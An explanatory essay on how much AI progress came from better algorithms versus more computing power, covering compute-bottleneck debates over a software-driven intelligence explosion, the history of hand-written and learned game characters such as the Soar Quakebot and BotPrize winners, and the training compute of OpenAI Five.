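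Gundlach and colleagues summarise progress from 2012 to 2023 as a gain of about 22,000-fold (4.3 powers of ten) from software and seven powers of ten from additional compute. The original study gave the same software gain for 2014 to 2023, alongside six powers of ten from compute. Extending its trend back to 2012 would raise the software figure to about 5.2 powers of ten. The seven powers of ten from compute agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which comes to about 12 million-fold over eleven years. GPT-4 used about 45 million times as much compute as AlexNet, which is a slightly larger increase.

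Epoch AI's longer-run estimate is that the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its budget and the length of its training runs the same would have gained about 27 times as much computation over eleven years. Better chips therefore account for about 1.4 of the seven powers of ten. The remaining 5.6 must have come from spending more money, using more chips and running them for longer.

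| Source of improvement, 2012–2023 | Powers of ten | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better software, including data | 4.3 | 22,000 |
| More computation per dollar of chips | 1.4 | 25 |
| More money, more chips and longer runs | 5.6 | 400,000 |
| All together | 11.3 | 220 billion |

Better chips therefore account for a fifth of the growth in compute and about an eighth of the total. Using the faster price-performance trend of recent years for the whole period would raise their contribution to 1.9 powers of ten, still much less than either of the others. On an unchanged budget, software would have helped a laboratory almost a thousand times as much as hardware. This conclusion depends on the software estimate. Whitfill's largest correction would reduce software's contribution from 4.3 powers of ten to 0.5, and better chips would then have contributed more than software.

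The 5.6 is harder to divide between money and time. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but they can't have supplied a third of all the growth since 2012. A third of seven powers of ten is a factor of about 200, and AlexNet took about a week to train, so a run 200 times as long would take nearly four years. Most of the early growth must have come from using more chips.

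Many of those chips were probably available before anyone used them for this purpose. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that machine-learning experiments from 2010 to 2018 used much less computing power than laboratories could have used. When developers saw that neural networks kept improving with scale, they began to build larger clusters. If so, compute grew early on partly because progress in software gave people a reason to buy more hardware. In 2012, a laboratory with AlexNet's budget was short of computing power, but a large company may have mainly needed evidence that a bigger network would be worth the money.

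### The price of using a finished model

All of these figures concern training. For a studio that rents a model, the price of inference matters more, and it has fallen quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year. It attributes the fall to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. If chips improved 1.49-fold a year, they would explain between a sixth and a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At a five- to tenfold rate, an hour of conversation with a shopkeeper character that cost a dollar one year would cost 10 to 20 cents the next for the same quality.

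## Do better algorithms depend on more computing power?

The shopkeeper table assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at any scale. So does the estimate that language-model software became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But an algorithm may save much more in a large training run than in a small one, and researchers may need a powerful machine to discover it. In both cases, some of the progress that looks like better software would not have happened without more hardware.

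### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain by running ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one modern component for an older one and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error.

Most components gave small gains. A newer way of representing each word's position in the text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44, and a newer formula for how strongly each unit responds to its inputs gave 1.17. The largest gains came from a change in how the network keeps its internal numbers within a workable range (1.87) and a better procedure for adjusting the parameters during training (1.67).

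The changes also produced a smaller gain together than their individual results implied. Four changes separate the modern Transformer in these experiments from one resembling the 2017 original. Multiplying their individual gains gives a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four together showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because it doesn't suit the other parts. Swapping one component at a time can therefore exaggerate each one's importance.

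Before the Transformer, many language models used a network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total to about 76 times. The figure of 22,000 is almost 300 times larger.

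### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted the error that no model could avoid, and found that the rest fell in a regular way as the training compute, C, increased:

avoidable error = A / C^α

The constant A and the exponent α differ between the two designs. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so ten times as much compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's avoidable error and 19% of a Transformer's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the avoidable error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. On these figures, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

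If the trend holds beyond the range of the experiments, the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. A typical notable model in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and at that scale even an early type of Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage.

Another improvement that depends on scale is a better way to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much compute make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The two methods work almost equally well at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but the newer one works better in larger runs.

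| Change | Estimated gain at the scale of 2023 models |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 |
| All together (from unrounded figures) | 3,360 |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements of the period may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Software therefore improved faster than hardware for companies that trained large models, but perhaps not for a games studio training a very small model of its own.

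### Why the baseline matters

Suppose a studio adopts a new training method and never changes it, but uses ten times as much compute every year. The method's advantage over the old one doubles with each tenfold increase. Someone who compares each year's model with the old method will measure gains of 8, 16 and 32, and may conclude that the studio's software doubles in efficiency every year. But the program hasn't changed, so a comparison with the previous year's method will show no progress.

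Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real designs. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. But it has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary modern Transformer, so its rate of improvement by that comparison is zero. A fast historical trend in software efficiency is therefore poor evidence that researchers keep finding new methods.

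The twofold figure may be too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found that the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. One puts the advantage at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP, and the other puts it at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, even more of the measured progress depended on larger training runs.

Forethought also estimates that if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the software gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. These figures use an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which had higher totals. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the progress disappears, and most of what remains comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

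### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates across about five powers of ten in compute, and that the way gains depend on scale might change over that range. Small errors in the exponents also change the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider, with the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs.

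The experiments did not vary the training data or include post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of fairly easy tests, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

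Despite these results, better algorithms still depend on hardware. Patel and Han think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that comparisons of small models cannot detect. They also suspect that carefully filtering text helps small models most, because large models have room to learn from poorer material. If so, some gains from data shrink with scale, while the Transformer's advantage grows.

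### How much compute did the inventions need?

A method that works best on a large machine can still take little computation to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation the original papers used. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single H800 graphics processor running at peak speed could repeat them in about 11 hours.

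Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they carried out the same arithmetic more efficiently and their inventors did not have to train a model to check the result. Some still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across processors, used hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Barnett asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a strict limit on computing power. About half used less computation than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half used less hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the computation used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware price-performance has improved. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028, excluding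 those that need almost no computation, will need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The figures omit failed experiments, the earlier work that an invention built on, and later tests at larger scale. Denain and Wu estimate that most research spending on computing goes to work other than final training runs, which suggests that these omissions are large. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of computing power may have used more than they needed.

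Hardware also influences which ideas researchers pursue. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in 2020: an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Transformers suit graphics processors because they can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to take them in order. This fit can't fully explain the Transformer's success, because Gundlach and colleagues still found a large advantage when they counted operations instead of hours. But it may help explain why so many people worked on improving Transformers and so few on scaling LSTMs.

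Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas are good. Kaplan's group chose the wrong balance between model size and the amount of training text partly because its models were small. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Teaching GPT-2 to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been useless. According to Forethought, more computing power reduces the need for good judgement in such cases. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM so easily that researchers could hardly have missed it.

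### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If good judgement can replace some experiments, a laboratory with more or better researchers should need less computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other at AI companies, using 27 annual records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

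They measured the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

Their first calculation gave 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by buying far more of it for each employee. The second assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation became cheaper. This calculation gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

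Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which calculation is right, and both use weak data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of its spending on research computing that year, although the two sources may define training differently.

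The assumption especially weakens the second calculation. That calculation holds training compute fixed, which under the assumption also fixes research compute. The result then depends only on how the number of employees changed with wages and chip prices, so it is very weak evidence that large experiments are necessary.

### Google DeepMind's two explanations

Google DeepMind's statements in late 2026 show how hard it is to separate the causes of progress, even inside a company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported in October seeing no significant acceleration in its own progress. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. According to the company's safety report on Argon, cited in Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*,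 AI wrote more than 75% of the code, but people still had to direct or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

In November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized software more. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he attributed faster development and better performance to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he did not explain how Google uses it. He also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change.

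The two accounts can both be true. AI agents that write code and run experiments need chips, so a company with more compute can also make more use of automated research. A technical success may still have little effect on overall progress. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one important component of Gemini's training 23% faster, but Whitfill and Wu put the saving in total training time at 1%.

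In an October interview, Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the whole industry is short of compute, but that some scarcity is good for researchers because it can lead them to more efficient algorithms. Neither he nor Kavukcuoglu compared what researchers have achieved with what they would have achieved on less hardware.

### Could automated researchers manage without more hardware?

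If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, a company could increase its research labour enormously without buying more chips. Forethought, a research group, argues that this could cause an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The main objection is that the automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the objection with a formula that economists use for production:

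speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's level, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit. If K stays at 1, the speed therefore approaches but never exceeds (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, for example, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's speed.

| Source of the estimate | σ | ρ | Greatest possible speed-up with compute fixed |
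|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, counting compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | No limit |
| Low end of Forethought's likely range | 0.83 | −0.2 | 32-fold |
| US manufacturing | 0.7 | −0.4 | About 6-fold |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments | About 0 | – | None |

Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually base them on cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many powers of ten. They also study the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. And AI researchers can often learn from small models, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine manufacturer cannot test its ideas on a much smaller factory.

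Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these, because the largest models improve as well. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

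This answer is less convincing if much of that progress came from using the same few algorithms at larger scale. Measured software efficiency could then have kept rising even as researchers made fewer discoveries, but it would have risen much more slowly with compute fixed. Epoch AI similarly criticizes models of the intelligence explosion for omitting the effect of larger training runs on the algorithms themselves, though the models do include the compute that experiments need.

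According to Forethought's 2026 notes, the slower historical trend is a reason to expect less from software alone, but there is also a reason to expect more. Larger machines may make new kinds of algorithm useful, so an explosion that began after much more hardware growth might find many improvements that do not exist at today's scale. The software progress that followed would still depend on that hardware growth.

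Automated researchers may make progress more easily by improving data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind AI systems could find by training models on different collections and comparing the results.

Forecasters who disagree about how much compute limits software progress still give overlapping probabilities. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, despite limited compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who thinks compute will be a strong constraint, gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance.

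An experiment could vary researchers and computing power separately, as the chess tests varied programs and machines. A company could give equally skilled teams, or equal numbers of AI agents, the same problem and different computing budgets, then test their best discoveries in a large training run. If a team with a hundredth of the compute found nearly as much, and its discoveries still worked at full scale, that would greatly strengthen the case for software-only progress. If extra researchers helped only the teams with large budgets, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would look more accurate. Epoch AI also proposes repeating the ablations at larger scales and measuring progress in post-training, which would show whether the Transformer's growing advantage is typical of recent improvements.

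## How human could hand-written characters seem on ordinary computers?

Most game characters have never been through a training run. Programmers and designers write their behaviour by hand, for ordinary home computers.

Laird and van Lent, at the University of Michigan, called games the "killer application" for human-level AI, the use that would make it worth building. They argued that for almost every other purpose, a specialised program was cheaper and easier to develop. But games would soon need enemies, partners and supporting characters that acted like people, and researchers could improve these step by step without first solving robot vision.

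Laird and van Lent also expected plenty of computing power. New graphics cards, and the coming PlayStation 2 and Xbox consoles, took over drawing from the central processor, freeing it for AI. They thought consoles might have dedicated AI processors within five years. They were less confident about software. Most characters ran on finite-state machines, which are lists of states such as "patrol" and "attack" with rules for switching between them, and they did not think these would scale up. They also believed that no company could spend more than one person-year on a game's AI.

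### A bot that sets ambushes

The Soar Quakebot, a computer-controlled character, played *Quake II*, in which players run through rooms and corridors, collect weapons and shoot one another. The game's own bots were hard to beat only because they had superhuman reactions and aim. In *Using a Computer Game to Develop Advanced AI*, Laird (2001) set out to build a bot that would win by outthinking people.

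The Quakebot had more than 800 if-then rules, which ran on Soar, a general decision-making program. One rule, for example, had the bot consider collecting items if it lacked an important one and had not seen an enemy recently. The bot then used other rules to choose the most valuable item and break the task into smaller ones, such as going to the next room and turning to face the item. The game updated its world ten times a second and Soar made 30 to 50 decisions a second, so the bot could make several decisions between updates.

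At first it only reacted to events, whereas expert players anticipate them. Programmers could have written an ambush for one particular doorway, but they would have had to do the same for every level. Laird gave the bot a general method instead:

1. The bot sees an enemy heading for a health item in a small room. If the enemy turns towards the bot, it stops planning and fights.
2. It builds a description of the enemy's situation from what it has observed.
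3. It applies its own rules to that description, as if it were the enemy. They predict that the enemy will take the item, leave by the only door and come back along the corridor.
4. It compares distances. The enemy needs three moves to reach the corridor and the bot needs only one, but a corridor has nowhere to hide. The enemy needs four moves to reach the room where the bot is standing, so the bot waits there beside the door.

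The prediction depends on the enemy having much the same goals and tactics as the bot. The bot stops predicting when the enemy's next move becomes too uncertain, and it leaves an ambush after a time limit.

The Quakebot needed 3 megabytes of memory and 5% to 10% of a 400-megahertz Pentium II, an ordinary desktop processor. That is a small load for one character, but the programmer in the same year's *Game Developer* article, who had 20% of the processor for a whole city, could have run only two to four Quakebots.

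A faster machine would have run more of these bots but might not have made them seem more human. In informal tests by Laird's group, bots that made decisions in under 25 milliseconds seemed less human than those that took 100 milliseconds. Bots with very accurate aim also seemed less human. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) reports that the number of tactics a bot used made no clear difference, though the results varied so much that they are only suggestive.

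### Khoo's objection

If observers don't notice extra tactics, a studio has little reason to pay for them. In *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques* (2002), Khoo, Dunham and colleagues objected that human-like reasoning used too much computation, since games typically left only a "small percentage" of the processor for AI. They also doubted that players would appreciate such reasoning. A player can't see a character's reasons, so a carefully considered action may just look strange.

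One example is *Half-Life*, a 1998 shooting game in which groups of marines attack the player and shout things like "cover me!". The marines acted independently and the game chose their shouts at random, but players often described the marines as working together skilfully.

Khoo's group wrote two simpler bots for *Half-Life*. One, Ledgewalker, shot at any enemy it could see. Otherwise it went down a list of behaviours, such as turning towards a sound, picking up an item or wandering, and carried out the first that applied. It took about 900 lines of code. Each bot used 436 bytes of memory while running, roughly a seven-thousandth of what the Quakebot needed. One machine could run 32 of them, the most the game allowed, if it did not also have to draw the game.

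The saving in processor time is less clear. Khoo and colleagues report that each bot used 3 milliseconds out of every 100, which is 3%, but they give the share as 0.3%, so one of these figures must be wrong. If 3% is right, Ledgewalker did not use dramatically less processor time than the Quakebot, although the two may have run on processors of different speeds. The evidence that Ledgewalker seemed human was also only anecdotal, from experienced players and visitors to a conference. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simple design made planning difficult.

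### Planning in *F.E.A.R.*

Monolith Productions used planning in *F.E.A.R.*, a commercial shooting game released in 2005. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) explains that the studio did this mainly because it was short of labour, with one AI programmer and many characters. In its earlier games, each goal had its own finite-state machine, and every exception needed another branch. When one game had unfit policemen who stopped to catch their breath, the programmer had to add a check for breathlessness to the machine that controlled every character's chases.

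For *F.E.A.R.*, Orkin reduced the state machine to three states, which did little more than move a character or play an animation. A planner decided what to do. The programmer gave each action a penalty, the conditions it required and the effects it would have. The planner then searched for the sequence of actions that achieved the character's goal with the lowest total penalty. A soldier who wanted to kill the player could attack at once, with a penalty of 5, or move to cover and attack from there, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The second plan had a total penalty of 2, so soldiers took cover when they could.

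The planner also let characters recover from failure. If the player held a door shut, a soldier would try to open it, then try to kick it in, and finally dive through a window, though nobody had written that sequence. Monolith could give a soldier and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy, and the rat would only patrol because it had no means of attack.

Orkin thought older techniques could produce each of the game's behaviours on its own, but the difficulty was managing all the combinations. Searching for a plan takes more computation than following a ready-made branch, so Monolith was using processor time to save programming time, much as Moravec had said programmers could do with faster machines.

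Five years after Laird and van Lent's forecast, the planner still had to share the processor with physics, animation and rendering. *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin, 2005) explains how Orkin made each search finish within a single frame. Finding routes and checking lines of sight took too long for that, so the program spread this work over several frames and stored the results for the planner. A soldier looking for a safe position, for example, checked one route per frame. This allowed behaviour that had previously needed too much processing time, but when Orkin spread the work over too many frames, the characters reacted noticeably late.

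An early version of the planner could handle conditions involving several characters, such as Bob being in one place and Joe in another, but it ran too slowly. In the finished game, each character planned only around his own situation, with one target and one weapon at a time. A faster processor could have allowed more complex plans. It might not have allowed more enemies, because the graphics limited their number. Players usually fought four to eight at once.

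Some of the most impressive behaviour needed no planning. A soldier who lost his cover moved to another safe position, and if a wall stood in the way, he might come out at the player's side. This looked like a flanking manoeuvre, but the program had no code for one. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, although no code existed to send any. The player soon met more enemies anyway and assumed they had answered the call. A soldier who failed to move under fire could shout "I've got nowhere to go!", which made him seem trapped rather than limited by the program.

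Players and reviewers liked the result, but many said the soldiers reminded them of the marines in *Half-Life*. Orkin thought this meant that game AI had made little progress in seven years, and was troubled that people seemed happy about it.

### *The Sims 2* and the case for pseudointelligence

*The Sims 2*, in which the player runs a simulated household, relied even more on the player's imagination. In a 2006 conference talk, Matt Brown of Maxis, the game's developer, said that it was more important for characters to seem intelligent than to be intelligent. In his experience, when complicated hidden calculations determined a character's behaviour, players usually thought the behaviour was random.

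Writers at Maxis made many "story trees", each describing a very short sequence of events. The game compared recent events with the beginnings of all the trees at once. When some matched well, it scored their next events according to the player's interests and the characters' personalities. Brown gave the authoring tools more credit than the AI, because the tools let a few people write, search and edit a great many trees. He thought such tools were much easier to build than a program with its own model of a good story.

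He gave the example of men's toilets. Maxis had written a complicated model of which urinal a character would use, in which he left a gap between himself and the next man unless he had an unusual personality. The model did not work reliably, so the developers replaced it with a random choice. Players just as readily explained the random choices by the characters' personalities.

This approach suits a game without a fixed plot, where something interesting has to happen but it hardly matters what. It works less well for a shopkeeper who has just lost his stock, because he has far fewer reasonable things to do next. Maxis itself changed its approach for *The Sims 3*, whose characters did some longer-term planning.

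Other developers shared Brown's view. Hingston recalls a talk by Jason Hutchens, lead programmer at Interzone Games, who preferred the word "pseudointelligence" because games need only the appearance of intelligence. One games entrepreneur told Hingston that game AI was "a solved problem", while a colleague of his heard from someone else in the industry that it was too hard. Both opinions make sense if the entrepreneur meant entertaining characters and the other person meant characters with human abilities.

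Bots that seem more human are sometimes also more fun to play against. In an experiment by Soni and Hingston, people played against ordinary scripted bots and bots with a neural network trained on recordings of human play, and found the trained bots both more human-like and more fun.

### The 2K BotPrize

In 2008 Hingston started the 2K BotPrize, a competition to build a bot that could pass for a person in *Unreal Tournament 2004*, another shooting game. The developer 2K Australia offered A$7,000 to anyone who succeeded. In the first contest, five judges each played ten-minute matches against one person and one bot at a time, then rated how human they seemed. A bot had to convince four judges to pass, but none convinced more than two, and every person had a higher average rating than every bot. The bot that killed the most opponents, more than any person, came eighth out of ten for humanness.

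The organisers turned off the game's chat because conversation would have made the bots easy to identify. The bots received data about the game rather than images. This data included a network of points showing where they could walk.

From 2010, players judged each other during the fighting. All the players, human and computer-controlled, carried a judging gun as well as their usual weapons, and could use it once on each opponent to label them human or bot. In the 2010 rules, a correct label killed the target and earned the shooter ten points, while a wrong one killed the shooter and took away ten points. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of the labels they received that were "human", and a bot needed more than 50% to win the main prize.

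In 2012, two bots were rated more human than people were on average. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* gives humanness ratings of 52.2% for MirrorBot and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin. The next best bot scored 36.0%. People averaged about 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*.

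| Humanness rating | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Best bot | 31.8% | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 27.3% | 51.9% |
| Average of the human players | about 50% | about 40% |

### How the winning bots worked

The bot UT^2 had a hand-written structure, but some of its behaviour was learned or recorded. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *UT^2* describes the 2011 version, which repeatedly checked a list of behaviours in order of priority and carried out the first that applied. Getting unstuck came first, because getting stuck against a wall is typical of bots. Collecting useful weapons, judging, fighting, chasing and exploring had lower priority.

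A small neural network chose the bot's movements in combat. The team produced it by neuroevolution, which starts with a population of very simple networks, changes them at random and keeps the ones that perform best. The team had the networks fight the game's own bots and selected the networks that did the most damage, took the least damage and bumped into things least often.

Selection for skill alone would have produced perfect aim, so the team added restrictions. The bot could not back away if there was a wall behind it, and its aim became worse with distance and movement. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the team, said in UT Austin's account of the bot that a network evolved to be good "also acted much like humans do". But *UT^2* says that evolved behaviour is generally not human-like by itself, so the hand-written restrictions are probably much of the reason the bot seemed human.

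When the UT^2 bot was exploring or stuck, it looked up a nearby path recorded from a real player and followed it. The team had people run through each level alone to make the recordings, because movements from a fight would look odd with no opponent present. Following these paths reduced the time the bot spent stuck, but the method worked only in levels where somebody had made recordings.

The team also copied human habits that did not help the bot win. It sometimes stood back and watched other players, as people did when deciding whom to label. It could also keep chasing one opponent when another target would have made more sense.

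Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian computer scientist, wrote MirrorBot. His paper, *MirrorBot*, attributes much of the bot's success to mirroring other players' behaviour. MirrorBot could copy the players in front of it, whereas UT^2 had recordings of people.

These bots do not seem to have needed unusual hardware. At the 2008 contest, teams installed their bots on the organisers' computers, and the game was written for home PCs of 2004. Schrum and colleagues describe their bot at length without naming the computer that ran it. The changes they report after 2010 are all to software, such as extra inputs for the combat network, more use of recordings and the habit of watching opponents. The bot's rating almost doubled in two years, while the game stayed the same. The players and judges also changed, so this is not a controlled test, but it is good evidence that software had been limiting the bot.

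### How much the 2012 result proves

MirrorBot's rating works out to 12 "human" votes out of 23 judgments, and UT^2's to 14 out of 27, so either bot would have missed the threshold with one vote fewer. If judges called a bot human about 40% of the time, the same rate as for people, it would still get at least 12 of 23 votes by chance about one time in six. Miikkulainen said the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest the month before. The scores are reasonable evidence that the bots seemed about as human as people did, but weak evidence that they seemed more human.

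The judges were also poor at recognising people. They called the human players human only 40% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. In 2010, five of the seven human players scored below 50%. Between 2010 and 2012 the bots' scores rose while the people's fell, perhaps because better bots made the judges more suspicious. A bot's score is therefore hard to interpret against a 50% threshold without knowing how people score.

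Shooting games make the imitation easier as well. A player sees an opponent for a few seconds at a time, usually while under fire, and cannot ask it anything. Hingston said from the start that he would not call a bot intelligent for passing. He was testing whether it could appear human, which it might do without being intelligent.

The 2008 contest had already shown how a more inventive judge could tell bots from people. One judge, John Weise, used the layout of the level to escape from his opponents. The people worked out what he was doing and countered it, but the bots never adapted. Hingston also imagined a weapon that turned part of the floor into lava. A person would see the lava, guess what it did and perhaps lure an enemy into it. The contest's bots would not receive a message that the lava was there, and a faster computer would not help them.

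## How much computing did it take to train agents that play as well as people?

The BotPrize bots relied heavily on hand-written rules and recordings of people. A program can also learn a game by playing it, and by 2019 two companies had used this method to train agents that could beat professionals. Both published enough detail about their hardware to allow a rough estimate of how much computing the training took.

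### Dota 2

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network.

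The network was trained through reinforcement learning and self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older ones. It received rewards for winning and for smaller achievements such as collecting resources.

In June 2018, OpenAI was using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores to train its game-playing agents. At the peak, up to 1,536 graphics processors adjusted the neural network while other machines ran the matches and chose the moves. Training took ten months and about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. A single H800 graphics processor running at its peak speed would need more than two years to do that much arithmetic.

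In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though its opponents abandoned 3,140 of them. It could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, followed hand-written rules to buy equipment, and received data about the match instead of images.

Someone who had played for eight hours a day since the game came out in 2013 would have had about two years of practice. OpenAI (2019) put its agent's practice at about 45,000 years, more than 20,000 times as much. The amounts of computation used by the person and the agent may have been much closer. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, two years of play takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as training OpenAI Five. Carlsmith's range extends a hundredfold in either direction, so the close match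 is partly luck. Still, an agent that needs far more practice than a person does not necessarily need far more computation, because it can use much less for each second of play. OpenAI's training used only about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of play.

OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms, and concluded that what it had mainly needed was scale. An earlier version had lost to professionals in August 2018. The version that beat OG had eight times as much training compute, and it won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one. (They played on the latest release of *Dota 2*, which favoured the newer agent.)

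In May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final network design and settings of OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as the original and won more than 98% of its games against it. The original had trained through more than twenty changes to the game, the network and the training program, and the team carried its skills over each time. What the team learned along the way cut the computation needed to reach the original's level of play by a factor of at least five. But they could not have started with Rerun, because they found the right design and settings during the longer run, so much of the original computation went into research.

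### StarCraft II

In *StarCraft II*, each player runs an economy and commands an army at the same time. DeepMind first trained its agent AlphaStar on recordings of human games to predict what the players did next. This alone placed it above 84% of ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

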